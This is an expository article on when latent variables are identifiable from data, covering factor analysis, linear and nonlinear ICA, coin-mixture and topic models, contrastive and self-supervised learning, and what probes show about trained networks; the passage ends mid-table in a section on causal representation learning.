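# Formal models of latent variables in natural data, and what they tell us about what a trained model has learned

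## What a latent variable is and when data can identify it

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model includes to explain the observed data. For example, a document's topic is unseen but explains why words like "pitcher" and "inning" tend to appear together. The temperature of a gas is another example. Statisticians and psychologists have long used latent variables. These variables also matter for machine learning because a neural network (a program with many numerical weights that training adjusts) receives only the data. People want to know whether a network that predicts the data well has also learned the latent variables that explain them.

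Several incompatible sets of latent variables usually fit the same data. When they do, a network's good predictions are not evidence that it has learned one set rather than another. Identifiability theory is the study of which assumptions leave only one possible set.

### The parts of a latent variable model

Suppose a class of pupils sits two exams, one in mathematics and one in English. The marks are the observables, the quantities that appear in the data. A teacher explains the marks by supposing that each pupil has some numerical ability *n* and some verbal ability *v*, which are the latent variables, or latents for short. The mixing function turns latents into observables. Here it might be (measuring everything from the class average, in convenient units)

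mathematics = 2*n* + *v*, English = *n* + 2*v*.

The generative model is the joint probability distribution over latents and observables. Here it consists of the distribution of the two abilities across pupils and the mixing function. A pupil is generated by drawing a pair of abilities and computing the marks from them. The teacher has only the marks, so the teacher can judge the model only by the distribution of marks it implies.

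Whether such abilities are real features of a person is a separate dispute. Godman (2024), in *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific Kinds in Psychology*, argues that the latent variables of mainstream psychology work well for classification and prediction, but fit poorly with the view that psychological kinds belong to individual persons, because the research behind them mostly compares people.

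### Same data, different latents

A model is identifiable when no two settings of its parameters give the same distribution over the observables. In symbols, P(θ₁) = P(θ₂) implies θ₁ = θ₂, where P(θ) is the distribution that parameters θ produce. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer simulates a coin flip by drawing a number from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 therefore gives the same chance of heads as a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 6, so no number of flips can distinguish them.

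Latents often don't need to be identified exactly. For example, it does no harm if two statisticians number the same classes differently. A model is identifiable up to a set of transformations if any two versions that fit the data distribution equally well have latents that differ only by a transformation in that set. The set might contain only relabellings, all rotations, or all invertible linear maps. The larger the set, the less the data tell us about the latents.

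The exam example already fails in an important way. Let *n* and *v* be independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one, as classical factor analysis assumes, and define two other latents by turning the axes through 45 degrees:

*g* = (*n* + *v*)/√2, *d* = (*v* − *n*)/√2.

One could call *g* general ability and *d* a leaning towards words over numbers. Rewriting the marks in these terms gives

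mathematics = (3*g* − *d*)/√2, English = (3*g* + *d*)/√2.

The new latents are again independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one. In both models, each mark has variance 5 and the two marks have covariance 4. Means and covariances fully determine a Gaussian distribution, so the marks have the same distribution in both models. Collecting more marks therefore cannot settle whether students have two separate aptitudes or a general ability plus a leaning.

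The data cannot determine the rotation of these Gaussian latents. The model is *x* = *As*, where *s* is the vector of latents and the matrix *A* holds the weights, which factor analysts call loadings. For any rotation *R*, replacing *s* by *Rs* and *A* by *AR*ᵀ leaves *x* unchanged, because the two rotations cancel. *Rs* also has the same distribution as *s*, because the density of these Gaussians depends only on distance from the origin. *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) describes this freedom as the primary source of non-identification in factor analysis. Practitioners usually choose the rotation that makes the loadings simplest to interpret, which is a sensible convention but does not come from the data.

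The freedom depends on the Gaussian being round. If each ability is instead spread evenly between the same two limits, independently of the other, the pupils fill a square in the plane of abilities. Linear mixing turns the square into a parallelogram whose sides point along the loadings. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the latents are no longer independent, because a pupil with an extreme *g* must have a *d* near zero. The only rotations and reflections that keep the latents independent are those that map the square onto itself, and these only swap the two latents or reverse their signs.

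This is the idea behind independent component analysis (ICA), which assumes independent, non-Gaussian sources and an invertible linear mixing. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove the general result for smooth densities. The proof scales the data so that only a rotation or reflection *A* remains unknown, and supposes that *A* turns independent sources into variables that are also independent. Independence makes the logarithm of the density a sum of separate terms, so all its mixed second derivatives vanish. *ADA*ᵀ must therefore be diagonal, where *D* is the diagonal matrix of second derivatives of the sources' log densities. For Gaussian sources the entries of *D* are equal constants, so every rotation satisfies this condition. For non-Gaussian sources the entries vary from point to point, so one can choose a point where they all differ, and then *A* can only reorder the axes and flip their signs.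 (The argument still works if one source is Gaussian.) The scale of each source is also undetermined, since doubling a source and halving its loadings leaves the data unchanged. These ambiguities in order, sign and scale are minor, but the result only covers linear mixing. If the mixing is nonlinear and unknown, independence and non-Gaussianity are not enough to identify the sources.

### Two kinds of coin

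When a latent takes only a few values, repeated observation can make it identifiable, as non-Gaussianity does in ICA. For example, a bag holds two kinds of coin. Someone draws a coin, flips it a few times, records the result and puts it back. The kind of coin is the latent, and the flips are the observables. Here are two accounts of what is in the bag.

| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the two kinds | 1/2 and 1/2 | 9/13 and 4/13 |
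| Their probabilities of heads | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.3 and 0.95 |
| One flip: heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two flips: both heads | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Three flips: all heads | 0.26 | 0.2825 |

With two flips per coin, the two accounts agree on the probability of every outcome. A network trained to predict the second flip from the first should therefore give heads a probability of 0.34/0.5 = 0.68 after a head, whichever account is true. Even if the network predicted perfectly, nothing in its training data would favour coins of 0.2 and 0.8 over coins of 0.3 and 0.95.

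The third flip separates the two accounts, and in fact it rules out every other account with two kinds of coin as well. Let *a* and *b* be the unknown probabilities of heads, with sum *s* and product *p*. Both are roots of *x*² = *sx* − *p*. Averaging this equation over the coins in the bag, and then doing the same after multiplying it by *x*, gives

*m*₂ = *s m*₁ − *p*, *m*₃ = *s m*₂ − *p m*₁,

where *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ are the probabilities in the last three rows of the table. Putting in 0.5, 0.34 and 0.26 gives *s* = 1 and *p* = 0.16, so the coins are 0.2 and 0.8. Putting in 0.2825 as the last number gives *s* = 1.25 and *p* = 0.285, so the coins are 0.3 and 0.95. The shares then follow from *m*₁.

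*The Sparse Hausdorff Moment Problem, with Application to Topic Models* (Gordon, Mazaheri and colleagues, 2020) traces the method to Prony in 1795. For *k* kinds of coin, the method needs 2*k* − 1 flips per coin if *k* is assumed, and 2*k* flips to check *k*. On account A, the chance of four heads must be 0.2056, and any other figure would show that the bag holds more than two kinds.

The observations need not be repeats of one another. What matters is having three views of the latent, meaning three observables that are independent of each other once the latent is known (a condition called mediation). Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, build on a theorem of Joseph Kruskal about three-way tables. Take a latent with *r* possible values, all with positive probability. For each view, make a table with one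 row per value, listing the probabilities of the outcomes in that view. The Kruskal rank of a table is the largest number *I* such that every set of *I* rows is linearly independent. If the three ranks satisfy

*I*₁ + *I*₂ + *I*₃ ≥ 2*r* + 2,

then the joint distribution of the three views fixes all the probabilities, up to relabelling the values of the latent. For the coins, *r* is 2 and each table has rank 2, so the sum is 6 and the condition just holds.

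Two views are too few for a reason similar to factor rotation. The joint distribution of two views is a matrix, which the latent model writes as a product of matrices. One can usually insert a matrix and its inverse between those factors without changing the product, so the data can't determine the factors. A three-way table that meets Kruskal's condition does not have this ambiguity.

Allman and colleagues extend the result to many observables by bundling them into three groups. With yes-or-no observables, 2⌈log₂ *r*⌉ + 1 are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up, so 21 are enough for a latent with a thousand values. The guarantee is generic, meaning that it holds except on a set of parameter values with zero volume, which includes cases such as two classes that behave identically. It also assumes that *r* is known. A model can fail to be identifiable even when it has fewer free parameters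 than the space of distributions over its observables has dimensions. For example, a model with three classes and four yes-or-no observables has 14 free parameters, and the space has 15 dimensions. But the distributions that the model can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter settings produce each typical distribution.

Documents fit the same pattern. In the simplest topic model in *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models* (Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues, 2012), each document has one hidden topic, and its words are drawn independently from that topic's word probabilities. Any three words in a document are three views of its topic. The frequencies of word triples therefore determine the topics, provided that no topic's word probabilities are a linear combination of the others'.

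Someone who knows the model exactly can still be uncertain about the latent in a given case. The entropy of a variable, H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), is its average uncertainty in bits. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known, and it is zero exactly when X determines Y. On account A, the kind of coin has an entropy of 1 bit before any flips. On average, 0.72 bits remain after one flip and 0.41 after three. Someone who sees three heads in a row can be about 98 per cent sure of holding a 0.8 coin.

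### From models to trained networks

A network's representation of an input is the vector of intermediate numbers, or activations, that it computes on the way to its output, usually taken at one layer. Asking whether a network has learned a latent means asking how its representation relates to that latent. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two versions of this question.

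Statistical identifiability means that any two models that minimise the training loss learn the same representation, up to a stated class of changes. If their representations are *f* and *f*′, then *f* = *h*(*f*′) for some change *h* in the class. These representations need not match the latents that generated the data. Structural identifiability means that every model that minimises the loss recovers those latents, *u*, again up to a stated class of changes, so that *h*(*f*) = *u* for some *h* in the class.

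The structural version is stronger. If every model matches the truth up to a rotation, for example, then the models also match each other up to a rotation. But models can match each other without matching the truth. Suppose the bag of coins really follows account B, and several people fit a model to pairs of flips, assuming that the two kinds are equally common. The equations then have only one solution, 0.2 and 0.8, so everyone gets the same wrong answer. Agreement between models is therefore evidence about the true latents only if the assumptions the models share are correct.

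Both definitions, like all the results above, assume that the data distribution is known exactly, which would take unlimited data. Estimating the latents from a finite sample is a separate and often much harder problem. The two accounts' rates of three heads differ by 0.0225, so using that rate alone, it takes roughly 1,500 coins, each flipped three times, for the gap to be twice the sampling error. Gordon and colleagues report that the sample must grow at least exponentially in *k*, the number of kinds of coin, even if each coin is flipped a constant multiple of the minimum number of times. Computation can also be an obstacle. Anandkumar and colleagues note that finding the maximum-likelihood parameters of a topic model is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases), and that the most popular heuristic can return poor solutions.

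A model can sometimes give useful estimates even when it isn't exactly identifiable. *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* (Cui and Xu, 2026) studies tests made up of right-or-wrong questions, where the distribution of abilities may take any shape. Exact identifiability fails for almost every parameter value, even after setting rotations aside, because a suitable change in the distribution of abilities can hide any small change in the parameters. But under regularity conditions the ambiguity shrinks faster than any inverse power of the number of questions, so a long enough test makes useful estimates possible.

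Even when the data identify a latent variable, a network may not have learned it by the time training stops. Networks learn by gradient descent, a long series of small weight changes that each reduce the error, and nothing guarantees that this process has reached a minimiser when it ends. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, trained small transformers (the network design behind current language models) on documents from a topic model. The best possible predictor for such data stores all the topics. When there were many topics, the transformers first learned a rule that predicts each word from its frequency so far in the current document, without using stored topics. They moved to the topic-based solution only once the training words outnumbered the parameters of the topic model.

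### Decodable, used, relied on

Three claims about a trained network are easy to confuse: that a variable can be decoded from it, that the network uses the variable, and that the network relies on the variable. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs its own evidence.

A variable is decodable if a probe can predict it from the network's representation. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, trained to make that prediction. The evidence is the probe's accuracy on fresh examples, which, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out, depends on the choice of probe and probing data as well as on the network. A probe can also be accurate when the network has done no more than copy its input. For example, if a network reads a run of flips from the bag of account A and its representation merely copies them, a probe could still make a good guess at the kind of coin, because the flips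 carry that information. A fair test therefore measures how much better the probe does with the representation than with a baseline, such as the raw input, a comparison that *Conditional probing* (2021) formalises.

A network uses a variable if changing that variable inside the network changes the output, so testing for use requires an intervention. After three heads, the correct prediction for a fourth is 0.79. Suppose an experimenter overwrites the activations so that the probe now reads "certainly a 0.2 coin", while leaving the input alone. If the network uses the variable, its prediction should fall towards 0.2. If the prediction stays where it was, the probe had found information that the rest of the network does not use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses similar philosophical criteria for representation, proposed by Harding in 2023, under which a pattern of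 activations must carry information about something and the system must use that information to perform its task.

A network relies on a variable if it generalises to new tasks as if it were using that variable. Probes and interventions on familiar inputs cannot show this, since two different methods may agree on everything in the training data. The evidence has to come from cases where the methods give different predictions. Suppose the coin network sees a fair coin, which was never in the bag, and 55 of the first 100 flips are heads. A predictor that relies on there being two kinds of coin will conclude, at odds of about a million to one, that this is a 0.8 coin, and will predict heads with probability 0.8. A predictor that tracks the frequency of heads will predict heads with probability about 0.55.

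Cagnetta and Christensen ran such a test by giving their transformers documents on topics absent from training. With 32 training topics and a vocabulary of 64 words, a transformer matched the topic-storing predictor on familiar topics but did worse than uniform guessing on new ones, as one would expect if it was treating each new document as if it came from a stored topic. With 8,192 topics, the transformer followed the frequency rule on both familiar and new topics. The first transformer's failure on new topics is better evidence than its success on familiar ones that it relied on the latent variable behind its training data.

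## Independent sources behind an unknown nonlinear mixing

Linear independent component analysis works because a linear mixing leaves very few ways to make the outputs independent. Most natural data do not come from a linear mixing, though. Turning an object or moving a lamp changes the pixels of a photograph in a complicated way. Nonlinear independent component analysis (nonlinear ICA) keeps the independent sources but lets the mixing be any smooth function with a smooth inverse:

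*x* = *f*(*s*).

Here *s* is a vector of *n* independent sources, *x* is a vector of *n* observables, and *f* is unknown. The aim is to find a function *h* whose outputs *h*₁(*x*), …, *h*ₙ(*x*) each depend on just one source. The sources may come out in a different order or on a stretched scale, but no output may blend several sources.

### Why independence is not enough

Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that independence alone cannot single out the sources. The standard proof uses a construction that Hyvärinen and colleagues, in their 2023 review, trace to Darmois in 1952. Take two continuous observables. Replace *x*₁ by its percentile among all cases, and replace *x*₂ by its percentile among the cases that share the same *x*₁:

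*y*₁ = P(X₁ ≤ *x*₁), *y*₂ = P(X₂ ≤ *x*₂ | X₁ = *x*₁).

Within every group, percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Knowing *x*₁ therefore gives no information about *y*₂, so *y*₁ and *y*₂ are independent. With more observables, each percentile is computed among the cases that share all the earlier values. The inverse of the map from observables to percentiles is a mixing function that produces the data exactly from independent sources. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) adds that the order of the observables is arbitrary and a different order gives a different solution.

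For example, suppose two exam marks, measured in standard deviations from the average, are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.6. Among pupils with the same *x*₁, the second mark has mean 0.6*x*₁ and standard deviation 0.8. So *x*₁ is independent of

(*x*₂ − 0.6*x*₁)/0.8.

The example skips the conversion to percentiles, which would only stretch these two variables. Starting from the other mark gives a second independent pair, *x*₂ and (*x*₁ − 0.6*x*₂)/0.8. For a pupil with marks of 1 and 0.6, the first pair gives source values of 1 and 0 (exactly average), while the second gives 0.6 and 0.8. Both pairs are independent and reproduce the marks, so independence alone doesn't determine which pair is right. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2019) calls this absurd, since any observed variable could then count as an independent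 component.

In this example the two pairs differ only by a reflection, which is a known ambiguity of Gaussian factor analysis. But the percentile construction also works for non-Gaussian data, so assuming non-Gaussian sources no longer resolves the ambiguity. Suppose numerical and verbal ability are independent and evenly spread. We can transform each one into a Gaussian, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and transform the results back to an even spread. A pupil at the 84th percentile for numerical ability and the 50th for verbal ability is then at the 76th and 24th percentiles of the two new variables. Across all pupils, the new variables are also independent and evenly spread, but each one mixes both abilities.

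The angle of rotation can vary with distance from the centre. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) points out that any map that preserves the even spread turns one solution into another, so there are infinitely many solutions. Allowing every smooth invertible *f* is therefore too permissive for identifiability, and *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) defines identifiability relative to the functions allowed for *f* and the distributions allowed for the sources.

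Researchers ran into the same problem when training networks to produce disentangled representations, in which each coordinate follows one factor of variation, such as an object's size or colour. Many used variational autoencoders, in which one network compresses an image into latents and another rebuilds the image from them, and added a penalty to encourage independent latents. Locatello and colleagues, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), proved a similar impossibility result and then trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, covering the most prominent methods. The datasets recorded the true factors, so the team could score each model. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the team found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

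### An observed variable that changes the sources

The way out that Hyvärinen and colleagues propose is a further observed variable *u*, called an auxiliary variable, that affects the sources. It could be the time of a recording, the previous observation, a class label, or the sound that goes with an image. The sources must be independent once *u* is known:

log *p*(*s* | *u*) = *q*₁(*s*₁, *u*) + … + *q*ₙ(*s*ₙ, *u*),

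where *q*ᵢ is the log density of source *i* for a given *u*. The sources need not be independent when all the data are pooled.

A linear example shows why this helps. Suppose numerical and verbal ability are independent Gaussians in two year groups. Both have variance 1 in the first group, while in the second numerical ability still has variance 1 but verbal ability has variance 4. As before, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives general ability and a leaning towards words. These are independent in the first group, but have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in the second. Only the original abilities are independent in both. Darmois's construction makes its outputs independent in the pooled data, but generally not for each value of *u*.

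The auxiliary variable *u* has to add new information, so it cannot simply be a function of the data. For example, if *x*₁ = *s*₁ + *s*₂ and *u* = *x*₁, then *s*₁ = *u* − *s*₂, so the sources are dependent given *u*.

With nonlinear mixing, the sources must also respond to *u* in enough different ways. At any point *y*, take the slope and the curvature of each source's log density. This gives a list *w*(*y*, *u*) of 2*n* numbers for each value of *u*. The variability condition requires 2*n* + 1 values of *u* such that the 2*n* differences

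*w*(*y*, *u*ⱼ) − *w*(*y*, *u*₀), *j* = 1, …, 2*n*,

are linearly independent. Two sources therefore need at least five values of *u*. Having many values isn't always enough. If the sources are Gaussians centred on zero and only their variances σ² change, the slope is −*y*/σ² and the curvature is −1/σ². The slope is always *y* times the curvature, so each source contributes one independent number rather than two. Hyvärinen and colleagues acknowledge that the variability condition, unlike most of their assumptions, is neither weak nor natural.

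Their training task is a classification problem. One dataset contains the real pairs (*x*, *u*), and the other contains the same observations with the values of *u* shuffled. A network learns to tell the two apart by computing a score

*r*(*x*, *u*) = *ψ*₁(*h*₁(*x*), *u*) + … + *ψ*ₙ(*h*ₙ(*x*), *u*),

and the probability that a pair is real is 1/(1 + e^(−*r*)). The network learns both the features *h*ᵢ and the functions *ψ*ᵢ. Each feature enters the score in its own term, so the features cannot interact.

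The proof that this recovers the sources starts from the best possible classifier. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the score equals log *p*(*x* | *u*) − log *p*(*x*). Rewriting the two densities in terms of the sources multiplies both by the same factor, the Jacobian determinant of the unmixing, which cancels in the subtraction. This leaves

Σᵢ *ψ*ᵢ(*h*ᵢ(*x*), *u*) = Σᵢ *q*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *u*) − log *p*(*s*).

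Now let *y* = *h*(*x*), assume *h* is invertible, and write each source as a function of the outputs, *s*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ(*y*). Differentiate both sides with respect to two different outputs, *y*ⱼ and *y*ₖ. Each term on the left contains only one output, so the left side vanishes. The right side gives

Σᵢ [*q*ᵢ″ ∂ⱼ*v*ᵢ ∂ₖ*v*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ′ ∂ⱼ∂ₖ*v*ᵢ] = *c*(*y*),

where *c* comes from log *p*(*s*) and does not depend on *u*. Write this equation for each of the 2*n* + 1 values of *u*, and subtract the first from the others. The unknown *c* disappears, leaving 2*n* linear equations in 2*n* unknowns, the products ∂ⱼ*v*ᵢ ∂ₖ*v*ᵢ and the mixed derivatives ∂ⱼ∂ₖ*v*ᵢ. By the variability condition, the only solution is that they are all zero. So no source can depend on both *y*ⱼ and *y*ₖ. Since *h* is smooth and invertible, a source also can't follow one output in one region and a different output in another.

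The order of the sources and an invertible transformation of each one remain unknown. When the log densities are too simple to meet the variability condition, as with the Gaussians whose variances change, a second theorem gives a weaker result. Under a similar condition on *u*, the network recovers fixed functions of the sources up to a linear map. For the Gaussians, these functions are the squares of the sources, so the signs are lost, and linear ICA may be needed to separate the squares.

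Hyvärinen and colleagues tested the method on five simulated sources with 65,536 data points, mixed by a random three-layer network. It did about as well as time-contrastive learning, an earlier method that trains a network to tell which segment of a recording each data point came from. The theorem assumes that *h* is invertible, but they did not enforce this in the simulation. They also finished with a round of linear ICA that the theorem does not require.

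A time series can also supply its own auxiliary variables. Liu (2025), in *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows*, uses each source's context, meaning its values before and after the current moment, as that source's auxiliary variable. Liu proves that this identifies the sources if they depend on their own contexts in sufficiently different ways. But the method can't separate two Gaussian sources that depend on their contexts in the same way, apart from a difference in scale, because any rotation of the pair then fits the data just as well.

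### Modelling the data, or restricting the mixing

The identifiable variational autoencoder, which Khemakhem and colleagues introduced in 2020, also needs an observed *u*, but it fits a full generative model instead of training a classifier. In this model, the distribution of the latents depends on *u* and must come from an exponential family, meaning that its log density is a sum of fixed functions of the latents with weights set by *u*. This is a stronger assumption about the sources, but the trained model can generate new data.

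A sparse mixing can make *u* unnecessary. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, assume that for each source, some set of observables has only that source in common. Three exams could meet this condition if one tests numerical and verbal ability, another verbal and spatial, and the third numerical and spatial, because each pair of exams shares exactly one ability, and a different one for each pair. The learner must then look for a mixing with as few connections as possible, because blending the sources would typically add connections. Together with some technical conditions, this identifies the sources up to order and an invertible transformation of each one. A version of the argument works even for linear mixtures of Gaussians.

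Zheng and colleagues take their results on images as a sign that the condition may hold in a number of practical cases. One reason for doubt is that a single latent that affects every observable violates the condition. For example, if the scene's brightness affects every pixel, then any set of pixels that depend on an object's position also depend on the brightness, so no set can single out the position.

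### Networks trained on pairs, labels and predictions

Developers train many image and video networks on tasks that resemble the real-or-shuffled test. In contrastive learning, for instance, a network is trained to give similar representations to two altered copies of one image, such as two crops, and different representations to different images. According to *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Lyu and Fu, 2022), Zimmermann and colleagues showed in 2021 that contrastive learning can recover the latents up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) if the distribution of the latents meets specific conditions.

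In a simple case, the latents are evenly spread over a sphere, and the latents *s*′ of a copy cluster around the original's latents *s* with density proportional to e^(*κ s·s*′). The network scores each pair by *β h*(*x*)·*h*(*x*′), where *h*(*x*) also lies on a sphere. With unlimited data and perfect training, the score must equal *κ s·s*′ plus a constant, which is zero if *β* = *κ*. The map from *s* to *h*(*x*) then preserves the inner product of every pair of latents, so it must be a rotation or reflection.

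Class labels can play a similar role. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) concludes that almost any classification task is enough to recover the latents up to a linear map, if the network minimises cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers, which rewards assigning high probability to the correct class) and the data follow the model it assumes. The argument is easiest to see when the log density of the latents in class *c* is *v*_c·*s*, plus a function of *s* that all classes share, plus a constant. Gaussian classes with different means and the same covariance have this form. The true log odds between two classes are then

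(*v*_c − *v*_d)·*s* + constant.

A network with a linear last layer computes these log odds as (*w*_c − *w*_d)·*h*(*x*) + constant, and at the optimum the two expressions agree for every pair of classes. If the differences between the *v*'s span the space of latents, which requires at least *n* + 1 classes, then *s* is a linear function of *h*(*x*) plus a shift. A latent whose distribution is the same in every class cancels out of these equations. For example, if lighting varies the same way in photographs of cats and dogs, the labels give no information about lighting, and the theorem does not imply that the network represents it.

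The newest of these results covers networks that predict their own future representations. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, describe several kinds of self-supervised learning (training without labels) as matching the distribution of representations to an assumed model. Training makes the representations probable under the model and also raises their entropy, so that they don't all collapse to one point. Their theorem concerns sequences and makes three assumptions:

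- Given the past, the next latent state is Gaussian around some prediction, with a fixed covariance that leaves some uncertainty in every direction. The prediction may be any function of the past, and the model has the same form.
- The encoder, the network that turns data into representations, is invertible on the data that actually occur.
- The predictions cover the latent space.

At the optimum, the representation then matches the true latents up to an affine map. The reason is close to the proof for auxiliary variables, with the past as *u*. Let *z* = *φ*(*s*) be the learned representation of the latents *s*. For a given past, the log density of *s* is a quadratic centred on the true prediction *m*, and the log density of *z* is a quadratic centred on the learned prediction *m*′. Comparing two pasts removes the squared terms and the Jacobian, which are the same for both, and leaves

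(*m*₁ − *m*₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹*s* = (*m*₁′ − *m*₀′)ᵀΣ′⁻¹*φ*(*s*) + constant,

where Σ and Σ′ are the two covariances. With enough different pasts, these equations force *φ* to be affine. If the covariance changed with the past, the squared terms would not cancel.

Mikulasch and Zenke tested the theorem on simulated videos of a dot whose position followed a noisy nonlinear rule, with a swirl distorting the images. After training, a linear probe recovered the true position with an R² of 0.94, where 1 would be perfect. Models that hold the prediction target fixed during each update, as the video model V-JEPA does, recovered the latents only approximately in this test. They also trained networks on photographs, and linear probes predicted the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with about 90 to 92 per cent accuracy. This shows that the representations are useful but doesn't test the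 theorem, because the true latents behind those photographs are unknown.

| Training task | Main assumptions about the latents | Recovered up to |
|---|---|---|
| Tell real from shuffled *u* | Independent given *u*; variability condition | Order, and an invertible stretch of each latent |
| Match altered copies of an image | Even spread on a sphere; copies cluster equally in all directions | Rotation or reflection |
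| Predict class labels | Classes differ by a linear term in the log density; enough different classes | Linear map and shift |
| Predict the next representation | Gaussian errors with fixed covariance; predictions cover the latent space | Linear map and shift |

The last three results fit well with the use of linear probes. If the representation is an invertible linear map of the latents, a linear probe can read every latent, although no single coordinate need correspond to one. The latents are then decodable, though the rest of the network may not use them. (Next-word prediction needs an analysis of its own, which comes later.)

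### Where images and text break the assumptions

All four results require an invertible mixing, so that each observation has only one possible set of latents. Photographs often violate this. A small object nearby can produce the same image as a large one far away, and a box can hide whatever is behind it. Text can violate it too, because the same sentence can have two meanings. The proof for auxiliary variables also takes derivatives with respect to continuous outputs, but text consists of discrete symbols.

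The assumptions about distributions are also doubtful. Cows tend to appear with grass, and knowing the time or location of a photograph will not always make the two independent. Latents that cause one another need different assumptions, which the next section covers. The altered copies used in contrastive learning do not vary equally in all directions either. Two crops of a photograph of a dog usually both show a dog, but their colours may differ a lot if the alterations include recolouring. In predictive training, a car approaching a fork may go left or right, and a Gaussian fits this badly because it has only one peak.

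Class labels raise a different difficulty because the argument relies on the exact log odds between classes. When classes barely overlap, as with clear photographs of cats and lorries, training can keep reducing the loss by making the log odds more extreme, and it may stop far from the values the proof requires.

Invertibility may be less of a problem for the encoder itself. Mikulasch and Zenke suggest that self-supervised networks may discard little information, contrary to the common view that they succeed by discarding irrelevant detail. Their representations often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while natural images are typically estimated to vary in only a few tens. This comparison shows only that the representations have enough dimensions, not that the encoder preserves all the information or that the images determined the latents in the first place.

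### How many samples are needed

The theorems above assume unlimited data. Lyu and Fu gave what they believe to be the first finite-sample guarantee for the real-or-shuffled method. They measure failure by the mixed derivatives ∂ⱼ∂ₖ*v*ᵢ from the proof, which are all zero when the sources are separated. Their bound on the average squared size of these derivatives has two parts. With a fixed network, the first shrinks roughly as *N*^(−1/4), where *N* is the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The second depends on how well the network can represent the ideal classifier. A larger network represents the classifier better but needs more data to train.

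The experiments showed this trade-off. With two simulated sources, five time frames, and 5,000 or 10,000 samples, recovery improved as the hidden layers grew from 4 to 64 units, then tended to get worse as they grew further. Lyu and Fu found a similar pattern in brain recordings when they used five learned features to predict whether a person's eyes were open. As with the photographs, the true latents were unknown, so this test measured how useful the features were.

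Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, claims a much sharper answer. Let the error *ε* be 1 minus the average correlation between each source and its best-matching output. Jiang's formula for the required sample size is proportional to

(*d* + log(1/*δ*))/(*ε*²Δ),

where *d* is the number of sources, *δ* is the allowed chance of failure, and Δ measures how distinguishable the source distributions are for different values of *u*. (It is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, between any two of them.) Jiang also claims a matching lower bound, meaning that no method could do better by more than a constant factor.

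The paper's simulations give the formula mixed support at best. Jiang reports that reaching an error of 0.10 with Δ = 1 took 5,000 samples for 10 sources and 25,000 for 50, so the required sample size grew in exact proportion to the number of sources. But another experiment in the same paper, with 5,000 samples, 10 sources and Δ = 1, gives errors between 0.53 and 0.65, and the error generally rose with longer training. The formula also implies that the error should fall as *n*^(−0.5), where *n* is the sample size. In direct tests of this, the early training set-ups gave exponents between +0.036 and +0.080, meaning the error rose slightly with more data, and the best later one gave −0.0014, which is practically flat. Jiang blames the training procedure for failing to find the best solution, and points out that the error fell when training started near the true answer. Even then, it fell only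 from 0.576 to 0.513 as the sample grew from 500 to 10,000, while the formula predicts a fall by a factor of about 4.5.

The theory also has a problem, because a positive Δ does not guarantee that the sources are identifiable. Suppose two zero-mean Gaussian sources have equal variances that change together with *u*. Their distributions differ across values of *u*, so Δ is positive and the formula gives a finite sample size. But for every value of *u* the two sources form a round Gaussian, so any rotation of them fits the data equally well, and no amount of data can separate them.

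## Latent causes identified by interventions

In natural data, latents often cause one another. Rain makes people open umbrellas, so rain and umbrellas are not independent sources. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, describe causal representation learning as discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations, such as pixels. The learner has to recover both the latents and the causal relations between them.

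A causal graph has an arrow from each latent to every latent it directly affects, and no loops. In the matching structural causal model, each latent is a function of its direct causes (its parents in the graph) and its own noise term, and the noise terms are independent. An intervention replaces the function for one latent and leaves the others unchanged. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds. A soft intervention changes how the latent depends on its parents. A perfect intervention removes that dependence but leaves the latent random, and a do-intervention sets the latent to a fixed value.

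### Why passive data are not enough

Suppose the amount a pupil reads, *r*, affects their vocabulary, *v*. The English exam tests only vocabulary, while the history mark depends on both reading and vocabulary. Let *r* and *e* be independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one. Account A in the table below is true, and the other two are alternatives.

| Account | Latents | History | English |
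|---|---|---|---|
| A: reading affects vocabulary | *r*, and *v* = *r* + *e* | *r* + *v* | *v* |
| B: no causal link | *r* and *e* | 2*r* + *e* | *r* + *e* |
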